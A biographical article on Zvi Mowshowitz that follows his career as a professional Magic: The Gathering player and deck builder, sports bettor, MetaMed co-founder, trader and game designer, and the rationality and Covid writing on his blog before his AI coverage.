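# Zvi Mowshowitz: from professional Magic: The Gathering to writing about AI risk

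## Who Zvi Mowshowitz is, and his career in Magic: The Gathering

Zvi Mowshowitz (born January 8, 1979) is an American writer. On his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, he has covered artificial intelligence (AI) news weekly since 2023, giving his opinion of each item. Readers come for that coverage and for his plainly stated view that advanced AI may kill everyone. He belongs to the rationalist community, which formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, studies how to reason better, and took up AI risk early. His main worry is existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. He writes nearly as often about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Before he took up AI full time, he bet on sports, traded, ran a medical research company and designed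 a card game called Emergents. Earlier still, he was one of the world's best players of an older card game, Magic: The Gathering.

### The game and its tournaments

The game publisher Wizards of the Coast first sold Magic in 1993. Magic's designer, Richard Garfield, had pitched it two years earlier as a game with hundreds of cards and more to come. Each player would build a deck from whatever cards they liked. *Magic and Loss, Part 1* quotes a line from the pitch: "You have no idea what's in your opponent's deck."

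Some cards are lands, which produce the mana needed to play nearly everything else, including creatures that attack and block, and spells that have a single effect. Cards come in five colours, each with different strengths. Red, for instance, has many damage spells. A player can normally put down only one land a turn, so cards that need a lot of mana can't usually be played until later in the game. Both players start with seven cards in hand and twenty life, and a player who runs out of life loses the game. Under the official rules from Wizards of the Coast, the first player to win two games usually wins the match. Between games, players may swap in cards from a sideboard, a reserve of fifteen cards.

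Players bring prebuilt decks to Constructed tournaments. In Limited tournaments, they build decks from packs they open at the event, often by drafting, which means picking cards in turn. Block Constructed allows only cards from one family of recent sets, so every player builds from the same small, fairly new pool. The Pro Tour, which began in 1996, is the top series of invitation-only tournaments with cash prizes. A Grand Prix is a large open event one level below. Players earn Pro Points, the usual measure of a career, for good finishes at either.

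### School games and the junior tour

Most of the story of how he started playing comes from three columns he wrote in 2005, about a decade later, and he admits to gaps. In *The Origins of Zvi*, he recalled watching students play in the hallways of Stuyvesant High School in New York and asking for a rulebook, which made them laugh. At a summer programme with no shop nearby, he bought ten cheap red cards and ten lands for a few dollars, and shared the twenty cards with each opponent.

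His first tournament, at a comic store in Queens, drew about forty players. He won it with a deck that destroyed opponents' lands, which worked well because hardly anyone there played enough of them. By his fifth visit he had a slower deck, built to survive the early turns, that included Unsummon, a spell other players didn't use. He estimated that he won about half the tournaments he entered with it.

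He then found Neutral Ground, a Manhattan store that charged almost three hundred dollars a year for membership and where several future professionals practised. Accounts differ on whether he played in the junior division of the first Pro Tour. A history of the tour by Wizards of the Coast (2004) lists him among the juniors. In *The Origins of Zvi Volume 2*, he says his parents would not let him compete for money on the Sabbath, and that he came only on the second day, for the side events. His version looks right, since the results in his official Magic.gg profile start with the junior event at Dallas in November 1996, where he won four matches and lost four.

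The junior players were not strong, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. He qualified for the next junior event, in Los Angeles in 1997, from a field of four people playing for two places. He came second and won a $5,000 scholarship, using an approach to drafting that he later called completely wrong in *The Origins of Zvi, Part 3*. Wizards soon scrapped the junior division and gave its players places on the main tour. In March 1998, he finished 12th among the adults, again in Los Angeles. He had built his deck alone, but on arrival he found a third of the field playing some version of it.

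### TurboZvi

By Mowshowitz's account, he became a writer after he hit Reply-All and accidentally sent a message meant for his team to the man who ran The Dojo, an early Magic strategy site, who asked to publish it. When he next built an interesting deck, TurboZvi, he sent The Dojo a write-up, and the site put it on its front page.

It ran on a card called Dream Halls, which costs five mana. Once Dream Halls is in play, a player casting a spell may "discard a card that shares a color with that spell" instead of paying its mana cost, according to the card text on Scryfall, an online card database. For example, a player with no mana left and two blue cards in hand would normally be unable to cast either, but with Dream Halls can discard the cheaper card to cast the more expensive one. The player can repeat this as long as they have a spell to cast and a card of a matching color to discard.

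That last condition is the difficulty, because each spell now uses up two cards, itself and the discard, so a hand of seven is only enough for three spells. The deck therefore needed spells that replaced the cards they used. The blue spell Ancestral Memories lets its caster look at the top seven cards of the library (the undrawn part of the deck), put two into their hand and put the other five into the discard pile. The caster thus replaces the two cards used with the best two of seven. Gaea's Blessing shuffles the discard pile back into the library when it lands there from the library, so the player could repeat the process. A writer at StarCityGames, a card shop and strategy site, described how the deck's player went through enormous numbers of cards this way before finishing the game with Lobotomy and Inspiration. Lobotomy removes a card from the opponent's hand and every copy of it from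 their deck. Inspiration makes any chosen player draw two cards, and a player who has to draw from an empty library loses.

Dream Halls helps both players equally, so the player who uses it needs to win quickly. The deck still caught on. Library of Leng, an archive of old Magic writing, lists another player's posts from September 1998 about a "new TurboZvi". MTG Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz* quotes the columnist Ben Bleiweiss, who later said that Mowshowitz had "broken more engine cards than any other player in Magic history". An engine card is one that a whole deck depends on.

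### New York, Tokyo and The Solution

His first big result came at Pro Tour New York in spring 1999, where he finished third and won $10,000 with another odd Block Constructed deck, Zero Effect. Magic was moving toward television, and before the final day Wizards had him shaved and bought him new clothes. He told Magic.gg that this was his best memory of the tour. That July he finished fourth at the US national championship, and in August he was one of four Americans who won the world team title in Yokohama, though he placed 69th as an individual. By November, The Dojo's *Feature Match* (1999) was calling him one of the game's most consistent players over the previous six months.

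Over the next fifteen months, he finished 269th, 202nd, 12th, seventh and 295th at Pro Tours. He then won Pro Tour Tokyo in March 2001.

The tournament used the Block Constructed format and had 270 players. Mowshowitz explained in *Zvi's PT Tokyo Report (Part 1 of 2)* that the winning deck was a group effort. Nine people had tested together, including the German champion Kai Budde. John Ormerod proposed a white and blue deck, and Scott Johns reworked it. The team dropped it when it kept losing to a blue, black and red deck. They returned to it near the end of testing, and Mowshowitz put back four copies of Crimson Acolyte because, as far as the team could tell, everyone was going to play red. Two other players suggested the deck's name, The Solution, on the second day of the tournament.

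Crimson Acolyte is a weak creature that takes two mana to cast, deals one damage, and dies to one damage. According to Scryfall's *Crimson Acolyte*, it has "protection from red", and for one white mana it can give any other creature the same protection until the end of the turn. Protection from red means that red spells cannot target the creature, red sources cannot damage it, and red creatures cannot block it.

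A red deck wins by killing the other side's creatures with burn spells and then attacking. Those spells cannot target the Acolyte, and red creatures can neither damage it nor block it. If the red player aims a spell at another creature, the Acolyte's owner can spend one white mana to make the spell fail. MTGTop8's *Pro Tour Tokyo 2001* lists twenty creatures in the deck, including four Acolytes, four Galina's Knights with the same protection, and four Voices of All, which gain protection from a colour their owner names. Most of the rest of the deck countered spells or drew cards.

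Players usually keep cards like the Acolyte in the sideboard because they do little against other colours. Mowshowitz overheard one competitor call the deck "really horrible" for having four of them in the main deck. In the third round, Mowshowitz didn't play an Acolyte. His Knights and Voices were enough, and his opponent could only aim burn spells directly at him, which was too slow. At least five of the other seven decks in the top eight contained red.

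The deck lost three times. One loss was to a red and green deck that Mowshowitz had helped to tune the day before the tournament, reasoning that his changes would improve it against everyone except himself. He lost to Kavu Chameleon, a green creature that counterspells can't stop. The other two losses were to blue, black and red decks that could get around his creatures' protection from red. Void destroys every creature of a given mana cost without targeting any of them, and Recoil, which returns a card to its owner's hand, isn't red.

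By the last preliminary round he needed only a draw. In *Zvi's Pro Tour Tokyo Report, Conclusion*, he recounts working through the six matches that mattered and concluding that nobody would miss the top eight because of one draw among them. He told his opponent, who was unsure of the math, that a draw was much safer, and they drew. He later put the chance that both would get through at 99.9%. In the final he met Tsuyoshi Fujita, who was playing blue and black, so he replaced his Acolytes with Crusading Knights, which have protection from black. He finished with 13 wins, 3 losses and a draw, and won $30,000.

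The deck builder Adrian Sullivan later wrote in *Sullivan Library* that The Solution was not the most powerful deck at Tokyo, but the one likely to beat most of the field. That seems right, because the deck's strength depended on correctly predicting what other people would play. Its small white creatures would have been weak against a different field.

In 2003 he won Grand Prix New Orleans in January and Grand Prix Pittsburgh in early summer, the second with Justin Gary and Alex Shvartsman as the team Illuminati. His results then declined, and he stopped playing regularly in 2005. The statistics on Magic.gg support his reputation as primarily a deck builder. He won 60% of his Constructed matches and 56% of his Limited ones, and his third place at New York and first at Tokyo both came in Block Constructed, where the card pool is new and the best deck may still be undiscovered.

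### The columns and "My Fires"

He wrote throughout this time. After The Dojo he wrote for several sites, including Brainburst from 2002 to 2004 and StarCityGames mostly in 2005. He also wrote for The Sideboard, Wizards' tournament publication. His column The Play's The Thing, about complicated situations in play, ran on the company's main Magic site in 2005 and 2006.

His best-remembered Magic writing is "My Fires", a seven-part series he began in December 2000 after finishing seventh at Pro Tour Chicago. MTGTop8's *Pro Tour Chicago 2000* calls the series legendary, and two years later Tsai (2002), introducing him to readers of the official coverage in *Round 2*, said he was still best known for one deck analysis. The deck was named after Fires of Yavimaya, a card that gives its owner's creatures haste, which lets them attack on the turn they arrive. According to azhdarchid, in *A Compleat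 History of the Magic*, it was the deck to beat in 2001, so a guide to it was useful to anyone entering a tournament, whether they played the deck or faced it.

He went through the cards, including the ones he had rejected, and gave a reason for each. Some of the reasons are arithmetic. In the third part of *My Fires*, he notes that Blastoderm, a creature that hits for five and soon disappears, normally threatens fifteen damage, which an opponent at twenty life can survive. With Fires in play, it gets one more attack, for a total of twenty. He rejected Kavu Titan, which is bigger if the player spends extra mana on it, because a popular card of the time could briefly remove it and bring it back small.

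Other reasons concerned his opponents. At Chicago he had played a single Earthquake in his main deck, expecting opponents to scout him. He wrote that "there's no reaction that doesn't benefit me in some way", since opponents who missed the card would be unprepared for it, and those who saw it would play cautiously even though he probably didn't have it in hand.

The fifth part covers play against particular decks. When two Fires decks meet, a player who can either cast a creature that makes mana or kill the opponent's should nearly always kill the opponent's creature, because an opponent who reaches three mana next turn can cast Fires. Unlike a bare list of sixty cards, the series let readers see exactly where they disagreed with a choice and redo the reasoning when the popular decks changed. The series is also very long, and he apologised for this a few months later in his Tokyo report.

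His tournament reports explain his own blunders in the same way. In the Tokyo reports, he describes naming the wrong card in the match he lost to the Chameleon and forgetting to take a useless card out of his deck in the quarterfinal. In 2005 he also wrote about how to play faster without playing worse, and in *Firing Back* he disagreed with a Wizards designer's account of a recent set.

### The internship at Wizards of the Coast

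Wizards hired him anyway. He had wanted to work there since he first reached the Pro Tour, and in *The Origins of Zvi* he announced that he would move from New York to Seattle and start as an intern on September 1, 2005. "I was born to do this", he wrote. If the job didn't work out, he planned to apply for a doctorate in economics. He sounded a little less enthusiastic in *Ask Zvi, Part II*, where he told a reader that his most important task there was to find out whether the job suited him.

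Mowshowitz worked in research and development at Wizards of the Coast, the department that makes the cards, on a group of sets called Time Spiral. He argued against Damnation, a black card that destroys every creature in play. Wizards printed it, and he later said he greatly regretted not finding the argument that would have stopped it. He quit in April 2006. In a blog explanation preserved by MTG Wiki, he said he liked his colleagues, the lunches and the board games after work, but the work had become a chore and he was "just going through the motions". Losing still made him sad, but winning no longer made him happy.

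### The Hall of Fame and after

Mowshowitz was elected to the Magic Hall of Fame in 2007, in the same class as Kai Budde. The profile on Magic.gg justifies his election by citing his Tokyo win, his originality as a deck builder and more than ten years of articles, and calls him "easily the most prolific writer in the history of the game". When he retired, he was in the top twenty for both lifetime winnings and Pro Points, but the profile suggests that he was better known for his decks and columns than for his playing.

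He said he felt joy and relief, since at least two deserving people were going to miss out and only Budde was certain to get in. The honour also let him enter any Pro Tour without qualifying. "I'll always be qualified, and that's an amazing opportunity", he said, adding that professionals forget how hard it is to keep qualifying. He said his job would probably keep him away from Europe and Asia, and that he could no longer put in the hours that the top players did.

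His comeback started well at the World Championships in New York that December, where he joined the Hall of Fame. He won eleven matches and lost five, according to *My Worlds Part 5*, and finished 27th. MTG Wiki lists nineteen top-level appearances from that event through 2019. His best finish among them was 22nd, at San Juan in 2010. He also came third at a Grand Prix in Portland in May 2013. The last tournament listed is Cleveland in 2019, where he finished 471st.

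Sources give different career totals, mostly because they stopped counting at different times. Magic.gg listed $141,460 in winnings and 236 Pro Points in 2007, and MTG Wiki listed $156,510 and 326 points in August 2018. The 2007 profile gives four Grand Prix top-eight finishes in its text but eight in its statistics. The results support eight, and he later added a ninth in Portland. His StarCityGames author page, *Zvi Mowshowitz*, wrongly credits him with two Pro Tour wins. He reached the top eight of four Pro Tours and won one. His median finish over 55 Pro Tours was 99th.

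## Gambling, trading and start-ups

After leaving Wizards in 2006, Mowshowitz worked in Denver, where he led the design of a cyberpunk trading card game, according to the notes to *Think Like A Game Designer*, a podcast by Justin Gary, his teammate at Pittsburgh. Mowshowitz says only that he tried to join a start-up making a game and that it "didn't work out very well". He made a modest fortune at poker in casinos outside Denver and then worked for the gambling industry in Las Vegas, according to *A kind of 'Magic'*, a Fortune profile by Hackett and Roberts (2020). He wouldn't tell them what the Las Vegas job was, except that it involved math.

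Accounts differ on the order of the next few jobs. Hackett and Roberts put his time at Jane Street, a trading firm, before MetaMed, the medical research company. Mowshowitz told Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, that he went from MetaMed to Jane Street, then traded cryptocurrency for about a year, then worked on Emergents. Neither account dates the Jane Street job. His version is probably right, because it is first-hand and fills the nearly five years between MetaMed's closure in 2015 and early 2020, when he was already working on Emergents.

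### Sports betting

A sportsbook sets odds on games and takes bets at those odds. For an American football game it usually sets a line, a winning margin that the favourite has to beat. If the line is 7 points, bets on the favourite pay when it wins by 8 or more, and bets on the underdog pay when the favourite wins by 6 or less, or loses. If the favourite wins by exactly 7, everyone gets their money back.

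The usual price is $110 to win $100. If one bettor takes the favourite and another takes the underdog at that price, the bookmaker collects $220, pays the winner $210 (the $110 stake plus $100) and keeps $10, whichever side wins.

The two bets rarely arrive together, though. If someone bets heavily on the favourite at 7, the book may move the line to 7.5 to attract money on the underdog. If a second bettor then takes the underdog at 7.5 and the favourite wins by exactly 7, the first bettor gets a refund, the second wins $100 and the book loses $100. On every other result the book makes $10. If p is the chance of a win by exactly 7, the book's average profit in dollars is 10(1 − p) − 100p, which falls to zero when p is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

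Mowshowitz told McKenzie that moving past 7 takes about 14 of the 20 "cents" of margin bettors count in such a pair of prices, leaving the book 6. In this example, the book's average profit falls from $10 to $3, which implies a chance of about 6% that the favourite wins by exactly 7. The book is in real trouble only if the line keeps moving the same way. If the second bet doesn't come until the line is at 9.5, both bettors win whenever the favourite wins by 8 or 9, and the book loses $200.

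Mowshowitz found some of his best betting opportunities when lines moved. He kept money at up to eight sportsbooks and switched between them on a single monitor in his apartment. He waited for the line to move at a book whose customers he thought were well informed, then bet at the old number at the other books before they caught up. Sportsbooks disliked this practice, which bettors call chasing steam, but mostly tolerated it at the time. Each bet took him through two or three web pages, yet he often placed three or four by hand before the lines moved, so he concluded that few other people were trying to do the same.

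Comparing bookmakers' prices made money even when the prices weren't moving. A bettor who risks $110 to win $100 has to win 52.4% of the time to break even. If most bookmakers offer that price on both sides of a game, the game is probably close to a coin flip. If another bookmaker has taken lopsided bets and offers a $105 profit on a $100 stake, someone who takes that offer makes $2.50 on average without knowing anything about the teams. The risk is that this bookmaker knows something the others don't, so Mowshowitz took such prices only where he had no reason to think it did. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, he suggested a shortcut for estimating the true odds of everything. He wrote that if you use the middle of the market at Pinnacle, a bookmaker that welcomes winning customers, "you won't be that wrong".

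His speciality was working out the price of a secondary bet from the main ones. If the home team is a two-to-one favourite and the books expect 42.5 points in the game, a bettor can estimate how many of those points the home team will score, or how likely the total is to pass 48.5. He found that sportsbooks sometimes priced such bets very badly. He and his partners combined these methods in a strategy they nicknamed "Metroid Prime". When one method turned up a possible bet, they checked whether the others supported it. They could be choosy. He told McKenzie that a bettor might look at a hundred markets in a day and find nothing interesting in 97.

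Winning created a problem because most sportsbooks don't want customers who win. By Mowshowitz's account, they rarely offer winners worse odds. Instead they limit the size of their bets, at DraftKings to a dollar or, in extreme cases, three cents. A new customer who starts by betting on the Romanian third league immediately shows that he is a skilled bettor. Sportsbooks also prefer ordinary fans because they can make more from them than by balancing the bets on both sides. A manager at a modern sportsbook who earned only the 5% or so that comes from balancing would, he said, look bad at the job. The sportsbook can see which customers are betting on what, so it can leave the odds slightly wrong and let less informed customers take them.

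According to Gary's notes, Mowshowitz also worked as a professional bookmaker, spending five years managing risk against very good bettors. He told Gary that any one game was random, but that over enough games "the truth wins out".

Mowshowitz has since changed his mind about the industry. In *The Online Sports Gambling Experiment Has Failed* (2024), he wrote that he had benefited greatly from betting. He had thought it did slightly more good than harm, and had hoped the same would be true of legal sports betting in the United States. As evidence of the financial damage, he cited research comparing the credit and debts of roughly seven million Americans in states that had and hadn't legalised sports gambling.

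### MetaMed

MetaMed grew out of the rationalist community. Its co-founder Michael Vassar had been president of the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He told VentureBeat that the idea came to him while Steve Jobs was dying of pancreatic cancer. He imagined Jobs gathering Nobel Prize-winning scientists and physicians to consider his case, and wanted to sell a similar service. Vassar founded the company in 2012 with Mowshowitz, Nevin Freeman and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. MetaMed's *About* page listed Tallinn as chairman, Vassar as chief science officer and Mowshowitz as chief executive.

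The PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel led a $500,000 investment, which The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) reported when the company opened to the public that March. Vassar told VentureBeat that a person who gathered all the relevant data might gain ten or twenty years of healthy life, and that he hoped to "humiliate" the medical system into improving.

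MetaMed sold its clients a report. Pogorelc describes the process in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*. A case manager talked to the client, and the company collected the client's medical records and worked out with the client which questions to ask. Researchers then searched the medical literature, checking for bias from funding and from journals' tendency to publish positive results. Sometimes they suggested a genetic test or a blood test. After about two weeks, the client got ten pages to read with a doctor.

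Prices started at around $5,000, and the largest projects cost hundreds of thousands. VentureBeat reported hourly rates of about $400 for a doctor and $200 for a senior researcher, so $5,000 would pay for perhaps 25 hours of a researcher's time. Insurance generally didn't cover the service. Vassar said it was for people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on medical care and been disappointed.

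MetaMed had closed by April 2015. Mowshowitz told McKenzie that the product didn't fit the market and that "we didn't understand marketing". He gave a longer explanation in an essay about people who want a symbol of a thing more than the thing itself. MetaMed's founders had assumed that anyone who believed the company could find life-saving information would pay at least a small fraction of what it was worth to them. Most people they pitched to didn't believe it, and most of the well over a hundred who said they did still didn't buy. Those who bought usually chose a project far too small for their illness, then haggled to make it smaller.

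Many clients were unhappy with their reports. The company took more than a year and over forty cases to realise that clients were judging a report by whether it looked expensive. One client showed the staff the kind of packet they had been hoping for. It was colourful and nicely formatted, but it was completely out of date and lacked the information the client needed for a very serious health problem.

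To explain this, Mowshowitz draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that people use health care largely to show that they care. A patient who follows the standard advice has behaved responsibly even if the treatment fails, while one who departs from it gets the blame for whatever happens next. MetaMed therefore began to present grey-haired doctors with good credentials and to make its reports beautiful, and had to raise its prices to pay for both. Mowshowitz says the staff cared too much about the research to drop it, but that a company under such pressure will eventually sell only the appearance.

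He calls the original theory "conclusively falsified", which is too strong. He admits that this was not a controlled trial and that he is biased about how good the reports were. Telling a founder that you believe in his product is also free, and someone who only half believed in it had good reason to keep the $5,000.

In *Personalized Medicine For Real*, Sarah Constantin, who was on the founding team, blames the team's inexperience more than the customers. They were trying to solve too many problems at once under the name of personalized medicine, and several turned out to be poor businesses. Genes rarely predicted which treatment would work, and where they did, doctors were often already running the test. The team had expected to catch doctors' blunders, but she never saw an obviously wrong treatment except where a patient had run short of money and moved to worse care. Her attempt to automate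 diagnosis failed because the software needed an impractical amount of human work before it could start.

Constantin does think they were good at finding places where standard practice lagged behind the evidence, such as mirror therapy for phantom limb pain, in which a reflection of the remaining limb creates the illusion of the missing one. Trials support it, but it never became standard care. These discoveries were hard to turn into something that could reach many people. In hindsight, she would have focused on rare incurable diseases, where families are highly motivated and genetic data really matters, and hired many more people who knew biology and medicine. She was so embarrassed about being a layman that she avoided contacting prominent researchers, which she now regrets.

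The two accounts are compatible, but hers makes his less surprising. If the company could beat an ordinary doctor only in scattered cases, patients could not easily tell whether theirs was one of them, and how the report looked was one of the few things they could judge. Tallinn's explanation was that MetaMed never handled enough cases to learn from them.

Mowshowitz still recommends trying to start a company. In another comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called MetaMed a potentially multi-billion-dollar company and said that founding companies offers the highest expected return in both money and direct impact, though most founders will fail outright. He added that the work is exhausting, especially for a chief executive, and very likely to corrupt a founder's values and judgement.

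### Jane Street and crypto

Mowshowitz had thought of himself as the best trader in the room, but he told McKenzie that he was the worst on his desk when he arrived at Jane Street. He believes any of his colleagues there could have easily beaten the sports betting markets. He won't say how they traded because the firm's methods are secret, but he has described one kind of trade in general terms.

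Index funds hold the shares in a published index, so when the index changes they have to buy the new ones, and everyone knows roughly when. Traders can buy those shares early and sell them to the funds on the day. Mowshowitz, who worked on the international desk, gave the example of funds that need five million shares. If traders have bought only one million, the price jumps when the funds buy, and the traders profit on the little they hold. If they have bought nearly five million, the price hardly moves. If they have bought ten million, there are too few buyers and the traders all lose money. Each trader therefore has to guess how much the others have bought, and stop buying when the total approaches what the funds will need.

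In sports betting, Mowshowitz looked for an advantage of a few percent, but at Jane Street a trade that reliably earned 0.05% in a day was a wonderful find, and he expected competitors to discover it within weeks. This made him ask of each trade why anyone was letting him make it, and what the person on the other side might know. He had asked much the same about sportsbooks with odd prices, but in finance the person on the other side was usually much better informed. He also came to think trading was more useful than betting, since people with real reasons to buy or sell get better prices when traders compete for their business.

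His own investing is less ambitious. He told McKenzie that he holds individual American stocks, partly for tax reasons, and is wary of any that traders are paying a lot to bet against. He advises the average person to buy index funds and forget about them.

He then spent about a year trading cryptocurrency, for a hedge fund according to Gary's notes. Prices differed between exchanges, and moving money between them took time. McKenzie adds that around 2017 many traders could not trade on several exchanges at once. The market was "just a feast" for someone who had spent years comparing sportsbooks.

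Mowshowitz has said little else about that year, but he has criticised at length Sam Bankman-Fried, another trader who moved from Jane Street to crypto, who founded the FTX exchange and defrauded its customers. Bankman-Fried claimed to value each extra dollar as much as the last. Mowshowitz thinks this is obvious nonsense, partly because a trader who runs out of money has to stop trading. In 2018 Bankman-Fried's trading firm was borrowing at 50% interest and, by one account, still gave away any profit left after expenses and taxes. Mowshowitz called this completely crazy for a firm in real danger of going broke.

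### Emergents

Mowshowitz returned to card games with Emergents, a digital game about superheroes. He designed it with Brian David-Marshall, who had opened Neutral Ground, the Manhattan store where Mowshowitz played as a teenager. Kathleen Breitman ran Coase, the start-up behind the game. She had also co-founded Tezos, a blockchain, which is a shared record kept by many computers so that no single one can alter it unnoticed.

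Players of Magic had always been able to trade cards, but the most popular digital card game, Hearthstone, didn't allow it. "When you don't allow trading, you force people to grind," Mowshowitz told Hackett and Roberts. A player who can't buy the one card they need has to replay the same parts of a game until they earn it, or buy random packs, known as loot boxes, that might contain it. He compared this to training a rat with food pellets. He also thought banning trade made players less inventive. If each card takes hours to earn, people will spend those hours on a deck they already know is good. As a teenager with little money, he had built odd decks out of cards other people didn't want, and he hoped a market would let new players do the same.

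In Emergents, players could buy, sell and swap cards, and the blockchain would record who owned each one. The company could also sell the actual card a champion had used in a tournament, with the record as proof.

Investors kept asking about Diablo III, a role-playing game in which the publisher, Blizzard, had opened an official auction house. People used bots to collect weapons and sold them to wealthy players, who could buy their way to the top. Many players hated the auction house, and Blizzard eventually closed it.

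Mowshowitz answered that Magic has the same sort of customer, "Mr. Suitcase", who turns up at tournaments with every card. Tournament rules limit which cards he can use, and Emergents would do something similar by matching players whose decks were worth about the same. This deals with the unfairness, but bots could still flood the market with cards and drive prices down. Breitman said in response that new players would get only a handful of free cards, and that the designers would make sure bots couldn't earn more by repetitive play.

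Few players ever tested these answers. When the pandemic began, investors stopped taking calls and the game stalled, while Mowshowitz spent more and more time writing about Covid. David-Marshall went on to found InterPop, a comics and games publisher that came out of Coase, according to Tezos Spotlight's *Tezos-based Trading Card Game Emergents TCG has Launched!* InterPop opened a public test version in August 2022, according to Invezz's *Web3-based digital entertainment company InterPop launches trading card game* (2022). The full release followed on February 6, 2023, and Mowshowitz was still on the team listed in Graphic Policy's *Interpop announces the Emergents TCG global release in February 2023*.

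That April, InterPop announced that it was ending development. Players could use the game and its marketplace until April 30, less than three months after the full release, and had until mid-May to claim refunds for their cards. Blockchain tokens called NFTs could still show who owned a card after the closure, but owners could no longer play it. Comics Beat (2023) linked the closure to the collapse of the NFT market and pointed out how impermanent these supposedly permanent goods had turned out to be.

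Mowshowitz blames the game's failure on its design. He told Gary that people who signed up didn't come back for a second day because the game had no outer loop, the designers' term for rewards that give a player a reason to start another match. He had set out to make a game that didn't depend on such rewards to keep people playing.

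## The blog before AI, and Balsa Research

Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, began with rationality, switched to Covid and then switched again to AI, according to his welcome post for new subscribers, which he updated in 2026. He uses "rationality" to mean changing your beliefs to fit the evidence, then using them to get what you value. He was already writing the blog by 2017, when he compiled a first list of its best posts, and it was then mostly about how to think.

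He considers himself a rationalist but not an effective altruist, although the two groups overlap and he often argues with both. He finds much to admire in effective altruism, but calls it "a very different set of norms and cultural constructs". He discussed what he sees as the movement's foundational problems in his review of Michael Lewis's book about Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor.

### Slack, simulacra and mazes

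The old post he most wants people to read is "Slack", part of a 2017 series on the costs of having choices. He defines slack as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". *Another look at slack*, a philosophy article on the idea, asks how a constraint could fail to bind. Economists' standard answer is that a constraint binds only if it changes what you do. A $100 spending limit binds someone who wants to spend $150, but not someone who wants to spend $60 and so has $40 of slack.

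LessWrong's page on slack quotes Mowshowitz's list of its benefits, which include being able to recover from mistakes, turn down bad trades while waiting for better ones, and plan for the long term. His own betting is a good example, because a bettor who has to make this week's rent can't be so choosy. He also wrote that a lack of slack "compounds and traps", presumably because each bad deal a person has to accept leaves less room to refuse the next. In the same series, he argues for bringing back the Sabbath as a rest from choices as well as work.

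His simulacra levels sort statements by what the speaker is trying to do. Suppose someone says "there is a lion across the river". At the first level, they mean there is a lion. At the second, they mean they don't want anyone to cross, whether or not there is a lion. At the third, they are showing they belong with the popular kids, who are too cool to cross. At the fourth, they are a politician who says it because focus groups showed that undecided voters like a firm stance against "trans-river expansionism".

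A simulacrum is an imitation, and the sentence has less to do with lions at each higher level. Mowshowitz describes this version as quick but not precise. It helps predict what would make a speaker take the claim back. A photograph of an empty riverbank should be enough to persuade a speaker at the first level, while the politician would want to see a new poll before retracting it.

In December 2019, Mowshowitz wrote a series of posts, which he calls essentially a book, about *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers. He argues that people in large organisations lose touch with the organisation's purpose and spend all their time manipulating the system. They come to think of such manipulation as good in itself, reward it in others, and side with one another against anyone who behaves differently.

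A later post, "Motive Ambiguity", develops one part of the argument, that people sometimes choose a worse way of doing something to prove what they care about. A manager with two equally profitable plans might pick the one that is worse for the staff, so that nobody suspects him of considering their comfort. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about MetaMed's clients, who wanted reports that looked expensive. Jackall studied only a handful of American companies, though, so the claim about large organisations in general depends heavily on Mowshowitz's own reasoning.

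### The Covid posts

Mowshowitz says he never intended to write about Covid every week. He warned friends and co-workers early but published nothing until March 2, 2020, because he wondered who he was to say anything. More posts followed, including one called "Seemingly Popular Covid-19 Model is Obvious Nonsense". An online debate with Robin Hanson, the economist whose view of health care he had applied to MetaMed, encouraged him to do more. On April 17 he published what became the first of his weekly posts.

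He wrote in *Covid 5/26/22* (2022) that he tried to model the posts on Money Stuff, Matt Levine's finance newsletter. A typical post compared the week's cases and deaths in the United States with his predictions, made a prediction for the following week, and then commented on the news and research. He was often scathing about both public health agencies and studies. In *Covid 8/4/22* (2022), he criticized a paper that credited college vaccine mandates with preventing 5.4 deaths per 100,000 people in the surrounding counties. The researchers had adjusted for voting patterns and earlier vaccination rates, but he thought that places with mandates were also more cautious in other ways, so he treated the figure as roughly an upper limit on the combined effect of all their precautions.

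His weekly predictions were sometimes very close. According to *Covid 7/21/22* (2022), he had predicted 2,450 deaths for the previous week, and the states reported 2,453. Two weeks later, cases fell by 10% and deaths rose by 3%, when he had expected cases to rise by 5% and deaths to fall by 3%.

Other writers came to depend on the posts. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions in *Mantic Monday* that he showed Mowshowitz a draft about the coronavirus and made the edits Mowshowitz asked for. In *Bet with Zvi about Omicron*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) called Mowshowitz's Covid work high-quality while explaining why he was betting against him.

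As the pandemic faded, Mowshowitz's weekly Covid posts increasingly covered other subjects. In late July 2022 about a quarter of the material was unrelated to Covid, and two weeks later most of it was. He said he was mostly fine with the series becoming a general weekly roundup. The following year he used much the same format for AI.

### How good were his forecasts?

Mowshowitz published his first post on the Omicron variant on November 26, 2021. He had almost finished it when the World Health Organization named the variant, so he had to replace "Nu" with "Omicron" about 25 times. He ended it with a list of probabilities, which he asked readers not to take too seriously.

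By the end of the year, Omicron was already dominant in the United States, according to Commonweal (2021). It was an estimated two to three times as contagious as Delta, the previous variant, and two doses of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine were only 30 to 35% effective against it. *Covid 3/17/22* (2022) reported that Omicron had by then been through every major country except China.

| Forecast | His probability | What happened |
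|---|---|---|
| Omicron displaces Delta | 70% | Yes |
| It spreads at least twice as well as Delta | 30% | Yes, by the estimates at the end of the year |
| It significantly weakens immunity | 50% | Yes |
| It is significantly more virulent than Delta | 25% | No, the average case was milder |
| Vaccinated and previously infected people lose their protection against severe disease | 5% | No |
| The United States faces overwhelmed hospitals, new large lockdowns and the like | 20% | Partly: hospital numbers broke records, but there were no large lockdowns |

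The 30% looks too low. He had seen estimates that Omicron spread 170% or 500% better than Delta, but he discounted them because new variants often spread unusually fast at first. He was right to doubt the 500%, but two to three times as contagious means 100 to 200% better. The rest of the list holds up well, though six loosely worded forecasts are a weak test. Three days later, in *Omicron Variant Post #2*, he told readers to treat a lack of news as good news, because the worse things were going to get, the sooner the signs would appear.

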